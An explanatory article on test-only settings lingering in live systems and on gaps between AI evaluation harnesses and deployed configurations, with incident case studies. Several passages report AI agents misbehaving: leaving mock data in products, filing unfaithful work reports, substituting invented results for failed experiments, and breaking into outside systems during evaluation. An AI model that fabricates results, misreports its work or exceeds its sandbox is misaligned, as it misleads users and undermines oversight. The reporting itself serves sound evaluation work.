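# Test-only settings in live systems, and evaluation settings that differ from deployment

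## What test-only settings are and how they cause harm

A test-only configuration is any setting, code, data, credential or permission that exists for testing and should have no effect in a live system. A live system, which engineers usually call "production", serves real users or handles real records. For example, a shop till in training mode lets a trainee ring up sales, open the drawer and print receipts without adding anything to the accounts. If nobody switches training mode off before the shop opens, the till appears to work normally all day, but the shop has no record of its takings.

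Artificial intelligence can have the opposite problem, in which a setting used in testing is missing from the live system. Companies and public bodies evaluate AI models by giving them sets of tasks and scoring the answers according to a rule. The model often runs with different instructions, tools and restrictions during the evaluation than when the public uses it. A setting that raised or lowered the score may therefore be missing from the product, so the score describes a different system from the one people use.

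### Why organisations test on a copy

Testers try to make software fail, so testing is best kept away from the systems customers use. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control that has organisations try out changes in a separate test environment and check them for flaws, incompatibilities and malice before they go live. The separation can be physical, with different machines, or logical, with barriers between programs that share machines. Activity in the test environment must not affect the live system, and live information must not leak into the test environment.

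NIST also wants the test environment to mirror the live one as far as practicable, so that the results are representative. The two demands conflict. If a copy of a shop's payment system took real payments, it would match the original closely, but every test would charge somebody's card. So testers replace the connections that could do harm with stand-ins, and accept that the copy differs from the original at those points. Organisations also manage the two environments differently. Live configurations need stability, as NIST notes, while test configurations need flexibility, so the two can easily drift apart.

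The things that testers add are mostly small and sensible. All the examples below come from an imaginary chain of shops.

| Addition | What it is | What happens if it stays in the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Test filter | A rule that recognises test records and keeps them out of real processing or reports, such as "skip any cashier whose name begins with TEST" | The sales of a real cashier named Testa vanish from the accounts |
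| Synthetic data | Made-up records that testers use in place of real ones, such as a thousand invented customers | The shop posts catalogues to nobody and overstates its customer base |
| Flag | A stored value that switches a piece of code on or off without changing the code, such as "new discount rules: on" | Customers get discounts from half-finished rules |
| Debug output | Extra messages that help programmers follow what the program does, such as the full card number at each payment | Card numbers pile up in a file that many employees can open |
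| Test credentials | A login that the testers share, such as "manager" with the password 1234 | Anyone who guesses the password has a manager's powers |
| Relaxed permissions | A check that testers suspend to save time, such as a manager's approval for refunds | Any cashier can refund anything |
| Simulated service | A stand-in for an outside system, such as a pretend card network that approves every payment | Goods leave the shop and no money arrives |

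Feature flags blur the line between the test and live environments more than other test-only settings do. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes how teams send incomplete and untested code to the live system behind a flag that they may never turn on. He also imagines a team that tests a new algorithm in the live system by turning it on only for requests that carry a special cookie, which the testers set in their own browsers. This lets the testers try the code on the same machines that will serve the public, but it also means that only one stored value, or one rule about cookies, keeps unfinished code from reaching customers.

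### What surrounds an AI model

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the model on its own has no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a web search, but other code has to run it.

That other code is part of the scaffold, the code around an AI model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and controls when it stops. A model with a scaffold can work as an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal. In a travel company's booking agent, for example, the model writes a request for Friday flights to Oslo, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the results as text. They continue this way until the customer has a ticket or the agent reaches a limit of, say, twenty steps.

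Several further settings shape what the travel company's customers get:

- The system prompt is the standing text that the company places ahead of every conversation, for instance an instruction to quote only fares from its own list.
- The reasoning-effort setting governs how much working the model produces before it answers. More effort costs more time and money and often helps on hard problems. The travel company might choose a low setting to keep replies quick, while an evaluator chooses the highest to find out the most the model can do.
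- Safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring and access limits that a company places around a model to prevent misuse. A classifier, in this sense, is a separate program that screens requests or replies and blocks some of them, such as a request for help with a stolen card.

Safeguards such as classifiers are separate from the model's own training. When a model is trained to refuse certain requests, every copy of it has that training. A classifier protects only the copies connected to it, and an evaluator may well test a copy that has no classifier.

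The evaluation harness is everything that goes into producing a test score: the tasks, the scaffold, the model settings, the computing environment and the scoring rule. The deployed configuration is the model version, system prompt, scaffold, settings, serving hardware and safeguards that users get. In a rough comparison with a driving test, the harness is the set route, the instructor's dual-control car and the examiner's marking sheet, while the deployed configuration is the family car on a wet motorway.

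The scoring rule belongs in the list because it can change a score on its own. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a grading rule that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The computing environment can also change a score. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tasks because it could read the history that earlier attempts had left on the machine.

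The vocabulary is not settled. Hugging Face separates scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and runs its tools), but says that many of these words have no universally accepted definition. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution harness" for the same layer. Readers of a report on an AI system therefore have to check whether "harness" means the code around the model or the whole test apparatus.

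Evaluation practice is also unsettled. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance that ran until the end of March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI evaluation, puts agents outside the formal scope of its best-practice document because they raise extra questions about scaffold design and the sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which an agent runs. The document also leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards.

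### Three ways for things to go wrong

**A test setting stays active in a live system.** MITRE's *CWE-489*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a login page to which programmers added an optional input called "debug". When a request includes that input, the page skips the password check. The input does not appear on the form, so ordinary customers never come across it, but anyone who knows about it can get in by adding a few characters to the web address. MITRE explains that such entry points are dangerous because nobody considers them during design or testing, and they fall outside the conditions in which the product should operate. At worst, they give an attacker complete control of the application and its server.

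Harm can also occur without an attacker. Citigroup left real trades out of reports to its regulator for years because of a test filter. Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when a reused flag activated retired code.

**A test environment reaches live systems.** Each test setting may be right for the test environment, but the barrier between that environment and the live systems fails. For example, the shop's test copy might still hold the address of the real mail server, so a tester who checks the "your order is late" message sends it to forty thousand people. Moving live data into the test environment can also cause harm. If someone fills the test copy with real customer records to make it realistic, those records are protected only by the test password, 1234.

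The test script limits the damage ordinary software can do, because the program roughly follows the script. An AI agent generates its own next step, so it can cause serious harm through a gap in the barrier that no script would have touched. This happened in 2026, when agents under evaluation broke into the systems of outside organisations.

**A test runs under settings that differ from those of the live system, so its result does not apply there.** This also happens in ordinary software. The arc42 software quality reference page *feature toggles* describes flag values that drift apart between the live system and staging, the copy that teams test just before release. A new feature passes its checks in staging but breaks in live use because the default values differ.

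For AI systems some notation helps. Write S(m, c) for the score of model m under configuration c, where c covers everything apart from the model: prompt, scaffold, effort setting, hardware, safeguards and, in a test, the tasks and the scoring rule. The evaluator measures S(m, c_test). The claim that a buyer or a regulator cares about concerns S(m, c_live). Between the two lies a difference,

Δ(m) = S(m, c_live) − S(m, c_test),

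and nobody knows its size, or even its sign, until someone measures it. To isolate the effect of the settings, the tasks and the scoring rule have to stay the same on both sides. The model has to stay the same too. If the company has updated it since the test, m has changed along with c and the difference mixes two causes.

Zhang and colleagues, who use nearly the same notation, B(M, H), report a result that illustrates Δ. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 55.0% with a bare scaffold and 63.5% with a fuller one, which condensed the model's working text, retried failed tool calls and added checks on the output. A company that tested with the bare scaffold and sold the fuller one would have a Δ of +8.5 points. If it tested with the fuller scaffold and sold the bare one, its test result would overstate the product's performance by 8.5 points.

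An evaluator probably couldn't work out the correction once and apply it to every model. The same change of scaffold raised the score of another model, GLM-5.1, by 13.0 points. The gap between 8.5 and 13.0 may be partly chance, because each combination had only two runs. But Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps. A scaffold that makes a model verify its work should help a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one.

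An evaluator may make c_test differ from c_live on purpose, for example by removing the safeguards to learn what the model can do without them. It is a mistake to then treat the resulting score as a measure of the product.

### Why these errors last

Most software faults eventually cause a crash or an error message, but test settings tend not to. The filter that drops Testa's sales works as programmed. The sales report comes out on time and in the right format, and its columns add up because the total includes only the sales the filter let through. The login page with the debug input still admits every customer who types the right password.

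The tests also pass, because they run in the one place where the test settings belong. A programmer checking the filter will confirm that it removes test records, but may never think to check whether it also removes the record of a real cashier called Testa. The pretend card network approves every payment, so a test of a normal payment succeeds whether or not the shop can reach the real network.

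Repeating an evaluation does not expose a mismatch either. If an evaluator runs the same test n times independently, the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but Δ does not change. Ten thousand runs give a very precise value of S(m, c_test), which can make matters worse, because the narrow margin of error looks like a reason to trust the number as a description of the product. Anthropic warns that automated evaluations can create false confidence when they do not match real usage, and advises that the agent in the evaluation should work "roughly the same" as the one in production. How closely the two must match depends on the claim somebody wants to make.

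Finding these errors requires comparing the test, or the live system, with something outside it. Reconciliation means counting what entered a process and what left it, and accounting for every difference. Shopkeepers do this every evening when they check the cash in the drawer against the recorded sales, and it would have revealed the till in training mode on its first day. A parity run uses the same tasks in the evaluation harness and the deployed configuration to measure the difference between them, as a grocer might weigh one bag of flour on both the old scales and the new.

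A configuration record lists every setting that applied to one release or evaluation run. Under NIST's catalogue, organisations document their configuration settings and identify, document and approve any deviation from them. Without such a record, a parity run can still reveal that two scores differ, but nobody will know which setting to change.

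## Separating test records from real ones

Organisations sometimes have to send made-up records through the same programs that handle real ones, as when a broker enters an invented trade to check its reporting software. They then depend on a filter to separate the two. The filter can wrongly remove real records, like the sales of the cashier named Testa, or let invented ones reach outsiders, who may believe them.

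### How Citigroup lost real trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regularly asks brokers for records of who bought and sold particular securities. Its staff use these records to investigate suspected offences and sharp market moves. The records are called "blue sheets" because brokers once filled them in by hand on blue paper forms.

Citigroup's brokerage arm answered these requests with a program from the mid-1990s. The SEC's *In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2016), an order whose facts the firm admitted, describes the program's test filter. Test trades had branch codes between "089" and "100", and the program left every trade in that range out of its answers. In 1998 the firm needed more codes for its growing number of customer accounts, so it introduced some that mixed digits and letters, such as 10B and 10C. The program treated letters as less than 0,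 so it placed 10B below 100, inside the test range, and left out that branch's real trades.

This fits a program that compares codes as text, character by character from the left, and stops at the first difference. A code falls in the test range if it sorts between 089 and 100, inclusive.

| Comparison | First character | Second character | Third character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B with 089 | 1 is above 0 | not needed | not needed | 10B comes after 089 |
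| 10B with 100, letters below digits (Citigroup) | same | same | B is below 0 | 10B comes before 100, so the filter drops it |
| 10B with 100, digits below letters (ASCII) | same | same | B is above 0 | 10B comes after 100, so the filter keeps it |

In ASCII, the character code on which most modern computers build, digits come before letters (0 is 48 and B is 66), so 10B would have sorted after 100 and passed. The error would make sense if Citigroup used EBCDIC, the code on IBM's mainframe computers, which puts letters first. The SEC does not name the character set, so this explanation is an inference.

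ASCII ordering would not have made the filter safe. Trades from a branch with the code 08B pass under Citigroup's ordering, which puts B before 9 and so 08B before 089, but ASCII puts 08B after 089, so the filter would drop them. A branch with the code 09B loses its trades under either ordering. The range made sense only while every branch code was a plain number, and the program did not check that they still were.

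Between May 1999 and April 2014, the error, caused by eleven branch codes, left 3,528 submissions to regulators missing a total of 34,412 trades. The SEC received 2,382 of those submissions, which lacked 26,810 trades covering more than 291 million shares and options. Another 753 went to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. An affected submission to the SEC lacked about eleven trades on average, a gap that is hard to notice without having seen the full list.

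Citigroup found the error by chance. In April 2014 the SEC asked for data on a large number of options, and the staff who normally answered such requests needed technical help to match the options to internal identification numbers. While helping, the technicians noticed that the answer was missing a trade it should have included. They reported the error on 25 April, and the firm corrected the code four days later.

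The correction applied only to future answers. The operations staff then checked submissions back to January 2010 and found more than 1,500 with missing trades. They had worked out that the problem might go back to 1998, but they didn't check the years before 2010. They told the compliance department on 1 July. The committee that decides what the firm must report to regulators did not take up the matter until 17 December. The firm told the SEC on 27 January 2015, nine months after finding the error, and supplied the missing trades in April.

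During those nine months, SEC investigators had no reason to ask for the data again. Someone who had traded through branch 10B might have been missing from the list of buyers in an insider-trading case, and the investigators would have assumed the list was complete. The SEC wrote that the omissions potentially affected numerous investigations, but it did not identify one that had gone wrong.

Citigroup paid $7 million, then the largest penalty for blue-sheet violations. The number of missing trades can't explain the size of the penalty. The SEC's press release on the case, *Citigroup Provided Incomplete Blue Sheet Data for 15 Years* (2016), also lists a 2015 settlement in which Credit Suisse paid $4.25 million for omitting more than 553,400 trades over more than two years. The SEC official who supervised the Citigroup case complained about the duration, which she called "an inexcusably long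 period of time".

The firm adopted three controls afterwards:

- It went through all of the filtering code to confirm that the program excludes only duplicates, tests and other internal transactions.
- A daily report compares, for every request, the number of trades that might belong in the answer with the number the firm actually sent, and reconciles any difference.
- Staff check a sample of answers by hand to see whether they include every trade they should.

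The daily count is probably the most valuable of these. A code review finds the faults that exist that day, but the next change to the branch codes could introduce another. The count would detect that new fault too, as long as its first number comes from the trading records before filtering. Citigroup had already added some controls in April 2013, but none detected the error, and according to the SEC none could reasonably ensure that an answer was complete.

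### Test data that people took as real

On the evening of Monday 3 July 2017, several financial websites showed the same share price, $123.47, for Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* counted 24 affected securities. Fortune (2017) reported that Amazon appeared to have lost more than half its value. Microsoft's market value appeared to have risen by $415 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation cited by PYMNTS. The American exchanges had closed early for the Independence Day holiday, and Nasdaq said nobody had traded at the false price.

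The $123.47 price was test data. Nasdaq described it as part of "normal evening test procedures" and asked the companies that republish its prices to go back to the official closing prices, according to DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%*. In a statement that Finextra printed, Nasdaq said the data had gone out over the UTP, a shared price feed, and that "certain third parties improperly propagated the data". BloombergQuint's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) reports that a Nasdaq spokesman identified Bloomberg as one of those third parties.

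A person close to one of those companies gave a different account, telling the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS, that Nasdaq had changed its testing without warning anyone. Nasdaq answered that FactSet, another data company, had shown correct prices throughout. This is fair evidence that a recipient could tell the test data from the real data that evening. It doesn't rule out a change in the tests, because FactSet's software might have handled a change that Bloomberg's could not. Either way, Nasdaq relied on every recipient to separate its test prices from real ones, and some failed to do so.

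A person can also mistake a test for the real thing. In January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran a missile drill, and a warning officer who believed the attack was real sent a live alert to the whole state. Although the officer meant to send a live alert, the incident shows how little separated tests from live alerts in the agency's software. The alert told people to seek shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

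The FCC found that the officer had picked the message from a drop-down menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" According to TV Technology, the software had no special wording for a live alert and no separate login for tests.

Having a second person approve the alert probably would have helped, because other officers in the room had heard "exercise, exercise, exercise" in the recorded message that started the drill and knew that no missile was coming. Better wording on the screen might not have helped, because an officer who expects a missile will confirm a live alert however clearly it is labeled. The agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. It has also asked its supplier to separate the test and live environments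 more clearly.

### Mock data left by AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software for users, have added a new source of test data in live systems. Programmers have long used mocks, which stand in for real data or components, while they build and test software. An agent may leave a mock in the finished product. For example, a shop that asks an agent for a customer database might get a page listing forty plausible customers that the agent made up and wrote into the code. No filter can remove these records, because they have no test code or other mark.

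In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They gave six agents 101 requests for websites and explicitly told them to build the backend, the part of a website that processes and stores data out of the visitor's sight. A separate AI agent judged 604 tests of the backends. Lu and colleagues scored the tests twice, once on whether the website gave the right response and once on whether the database logs also showed suitable activity. The table gives the results with the larger of two models, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

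| Agent | Passed on response alone | Passed with database activity | Share of passes that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 83.4% | 77.8% | 7% |
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2% | 39.6% | 41% |
| OpenHands | 64.9% | 35.8% | 45% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3% | 25.8% | 56% |
| TDDev | 41.2% | 10.8% | 74% |
| Bolt.diy | 35.9% | 12.7% | 65% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the weaker agents were "often using mock data to serve as the backend". They describe one website whose form accepts a submission and shows a success notice, although nothing processes or stores what the visitor typed. A website could also fail the database condition by keeping real entries in temporary memory, so the last column is not a count of mock data. Lu and colleagues also built FullStack-Dev, the agent that performed best, but human volunteers accepted 94% of a sample of 200 backend verdicts, so careless judging is unlikely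 to explain gaps this wide. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

To prevent the same problem, the instructions in *VISTA* (2026), a test of agents that build apps from visual designs, require real, seeded data from a server, "not hard-coded placeholders". Seeded data is also made up, but the owner can find and replace it in the database, whereas removing invented customers from a page's code means rewriting the page.

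Agents also use mocks heavily in the tests they write. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of changes by others. Within the same projects, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks belong in tests, which often need them, but there is a risk that someone will take a pass against a mock as proof that the product works.

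In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it with the real program.

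That case came from a collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 56 of them, the agent had treated a real but partial result as proof that something worked. To find out how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure covers every kind of misstatement, including miscounts, so it is weak evidence of how often mock data is to blame.

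Research agents can do more damage with invented data, because readers may mistake the output for a real measurement. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research, the coding agent Claude Code reported results based on synthesised or placeholder data in 8 of 10 tasks. When an experiment would not run, the agent tended to generate results instead of reporting the failure. The sample was small, an AI judge identified the cases, and the agents of early 2025 are long out of date.

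In a newer case, the substitution happened in small steps. An agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, had to combine the results of published feeding trials. The figures from one trial were in images that its web tool could not read, and the tool replied that it could not estimate them. The agent then wrote code that calculated the missing averages from an assumed typical weight gain. It reported effect sizes with confidence intervals, as if the inputs were measured data. The study describes this kind of failure as rare and notes that the agent called the step a "reconstruction".

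Invented numbers may also be a smaller problem than they seem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers by AI agents had passed an integrity check. The criteria that look for hard-coded values almost never caught anything. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searches the files for a reported number would have accepted at least 87% of those.

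To catch a number from the wrong experiment, a reviewer has to ask which run produced it. Developers can prevent invented data by forbidding tools to substitute it when real data is unavailable. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that early versions of its earth-science agents made up climate averages and cited real datasets as the source. The developers then banned all synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that can't reach its data must now return an explicit failure that names what is missing. An owner who commissions a website from an agent can make the same demand, so that an unfinished page shows an error instead of forty invented customers.

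### Choosing how to mark a test record

People who create their own test records can separate them from real ones in several ways. They can use a reserved code range, as Citigroup did, which gives test records certain values of a code that every record already has. They can add an explicit test marker, a separate field that holds only "test" or "real". They can also keep test records in a separate account or database.

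| Design | What it costs | How it fails when the business changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved code range | Almost nothing at first, but everyone who issues codes must avoid the range for good | New codes fall inside the range, and real records vanish |
| Explicit test marker | Every program that creates, copies or reads a record must handle the field | A new program or partner ignores the field, and test records pass as real |
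| Separate account | Somebody must keep a list of test accounts, and every report must exclude them | A reorganisation renumbers or reuses the accounts, and the list goes out of date |
| Separate database | A second system to run, pay for and keep similar to the live one | A new report or connection draws on the wrong database |

The reserved range is the weakest of these, because one code has to record both which branch made the trade and whether the trade is real. The people who issue new branch codes may not know about the filter, particularly if someone else wrote it years earlier.

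An organisation that can't get rid of a range can at least replace it with an exact list. The range from 089 to 100 holds only twelve whole numbers, and 10B matches none of them in any character set. A list can still let test records through if a tester starts to use 088 and nobody adds it. A safer filter also lists the real branches and holds back any code on neither list until somebody checks it. Branch 10B might then have caused an annoying delay on its first day, and Citigroup would have found the problem within the week.

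An explicit marker survives a change of branch codes because it doesn't depend on them. Its weakness is that some records may not have one, such as those from a company the firm has just bought. If programs treat a blank as "test", the new company's real sales disappear, and if they treat it as "real", its old test records enter the accounts. Programs should therefore reject blanks, which is inconvenient but makes the problem visible. The marker also has to work outside the organisation. The Nasdaq prices caused trouble at companies whose software Nasdaq did not control, so a sender that changes how it marks test data needs to warn every recipient and check that each is ready.

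A separate database gives the best protection against both errors, since a report that draws only on the live database needs no filter. But it cannot test the last step, such as whether a real alert reaches real phones, and it doesn't protect against somebody who picks the wrong system from a menu. A test account inside the live system can test the last step, but every report then has to filter that account out.

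A sensible default is to use a separate database for ordinary testing and an explicit marker for the few tests that must run through the live system. Whenever the organisation adds or changes branch codes, it can easily check any remaining filter by running the complete list of real branches through it. The filter should match none of them. At Citigroup in 1998, this check would have flagged 10B as soon as the code was added to the list.

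## Removing retired code, debug switches and test credentials

Citigroup needed a test filter for as long as test trades passed through its live program. But most test-only configuration is unnecessary once testing ends, as is code that a firm has stopped using. Removing either takes work and changes nothing customers can see, so people put it off, as the American stockbroker Knight Capital did for nine years.

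### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the main public account of its failure. The firm accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a program called SMARS. For each customer's "parent" order, SMARS sent out smaller "child" orders until the customer had all the shares. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 each.

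SMARS included a function called Power Peg, with a counter that tracked the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a flag could still activate it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. If Power Peg ran again after that, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete. Knight did not notice the fault because it neither retested Power Peg after the move nor used it.

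Many retellings describe Power Peg as a test program. The SEC's order does not, and refers only to functionality that Knight had discontinued.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. It planned to replace Power Peg with the new code and use the old flag to activate the new code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, which still had Power Peg. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

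The exchange's program began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

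In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in other companies. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets.

Four conditions had to coincide. The last column of this table is an inference from the SEC's description.

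| Condition | Year | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knight left Power Peg on the servers | 2003 | The flag has no old code to activate |
| Knight moved the counter without a retest | 2005 | Power Peg handles some orders, but stops when each is complete |
| Knight reused the flag | 2012 | The eighth server doesn't recognise the new flag, and mishandles or rejects some orders |
| A technician missed a server | 2012 | All eight servers run the new code |

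Reusing the flag gave one stored value two meanings. Setting it to "yes" turned on the new program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. During a staged installation, both kinds of server run side by side. Going back to the old code also brings back the old meaning, so staff need to switch off the flag first. A flag with a new name would have avoided the problem with almost no extra work.

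In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma calls the 2005 change the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious. This seems right, because anyone who installs software on many servers will eventually miss one. If the counter had worked, missing the server would have affected 212 orders and probably cost very little.

Knight had already had a smaller accident with test data in October 2011. It used the data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using it to generate live price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. According to the SEC, the firm did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

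### Whether the order explains the accident

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes the blog Kitchen Soap, objects to using the SEC's order to explain what happened. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argues that a regulator's job is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules. A statement such as "Knight did not have a second technician review the installation" describes something that did not happen, and does not explain why the people involved thought their actions made sense.

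Allspaw lists questions the order leaves open. Why was the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails, or others like them, arrived on ordinary mornings too? Why did the team think that removing the new code would help? Going back to the last working version is a standard response to a bad release, and Allspaw says nobody should find it surprising. He also suspects that the size of the loss affects how people judge Knight's precautions, which might have looked adequate if the firm had lost $1,000.

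A reader replied under the post that the criticism did not depend on hindsight, because the SEC's rule had required limits on orders as they reach the market two years before the accident. Allspaw answered that the rule requires "appropriate" limits and lets each firm decide what that means.

Allspaw is right that the order contains little information about the people, and this affects the choice of remedy. The SEC suggests that a simple double-check could have averted the accident, but if the installation tool had wrongly reported success on all eight servers, a second technician looking at the same report would have approved it too. A program that reads the code back from each server would have found the missing copy regardless of what the staff believed. The facts about which code was on which server are enough to show that the old code should have been removed, whatever anyone's motives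 were.

### Test keys that shipped in computers

A feature called Secure Boot checks the software a computer loads at start-up. Its top-level key, the Platform Key, has a public half stored in the machine and a private half that the manufacturer should keep secret. Anyone with the private half can change which software the machine accepts.

American Megatrends (AMI) supplies start-up software, or firmware, to computer makers. It gave them test keys for development and expected them to substitute their own, but many did not. Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine Secure Boot on UEFI ecosystem* reports that more than 10% of the firmware files in a scan of tens of thousands contained an untrusted key. Binarly, which sells firmware-security software, listed almost 900 affected devices. The earliest affected firmware came out in May 2012 and the latest in June 2024. LABScon's *PKfail*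 (2024), a set of slides on the same research, adds cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

The keys' certificates carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP", but no program rejected a key that carried one. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) confirms that the industry had no automatic safeguard to keep such keys out of finished products. Someone, apparently a manufacturer's employee, posted the private half of one key publicly online in a file with a four-character password.

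AMI told the CERT Coordination Center that it provides test keys for development, not for manufacturing. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor, said all independent firmware suppliers had at some time had a partner that failed to replace the test keys. If a supplier relies on each customer to remove something, some of them probably won't. It would be safer to ship no key at all, so that Secure Boot will not work until the manufacturer installs its own.

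Publicity seems to have helped. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025. Older affected machines remain affected if their owners never update the firmware.

Matrosov and Pagani also found a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in the firmware of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key had not leaked and that the company guarded its test key as closely as its production key. Matrosov and Pagani agree that the key had not leaked but doubt that the company guarded the two keys equally well.

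Some leftovers are harmless. Manufacturers shipped a debug version of an Intel security component until December 2024. Matrosov and Pagani compared it with the closest release version and found that the two versions worked in essentially the same way and that the debug version posed no security problem. They had to take both apart to find that out, which was probably more work than it would have been to ship the release version.

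### A test account with a path to executives' e-mail

In Microsoft's cloud, a tenant is an organisation's own area, with its own users and settings. In late November 2023 hackers whom the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into one of Microsoft's own tenants, an old one set up for testing. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how they proceeded:

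1. They tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, with few enough attempts to avoid a lockout. They got into a test account that lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.
2. They used the account to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more applications, and a new user account to approve them.
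4. They used the old test application to give the new ones access to mailboxes, and then read corporate e-mail.

Microsoft (2024) detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. The hackers had reached a very small percentage of corporate e-mail accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how a test account could have access to executives' e-mail. The test account probably had no such access itself, but the hackers used it to reach an application that could grant it. In its description of the attack, Microsoft does not explain why a test application had that power.

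Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure multifactor authentication. But such a policy may never cover old accounts. After the intrusion, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted existing work.

The subsequent clean-up shows how much a large company can accumulate. Techzine reported that Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, and Microsoft later put the number of tenants removed at 6.3 million. By July 2026 it had retired 1.4 million unused applications, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). These totals cover everything unused, and Microsoft does not say how many were for testing.

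### A debugging file in a public release

Anthropic distributes its coding agent, Claude Code, through npm, a public registry for downloading software. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher noticed that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code in a release to the original readable code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the file pointed to a complete copy of the original code in Anthropic's online storage. Anyone could download the copy, which contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines.

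According to InfoQ, Bun, the software Anthropic used, creates source maps unless a programmer turns them off. A list of everything the testers had added would therefore not have included the source map.

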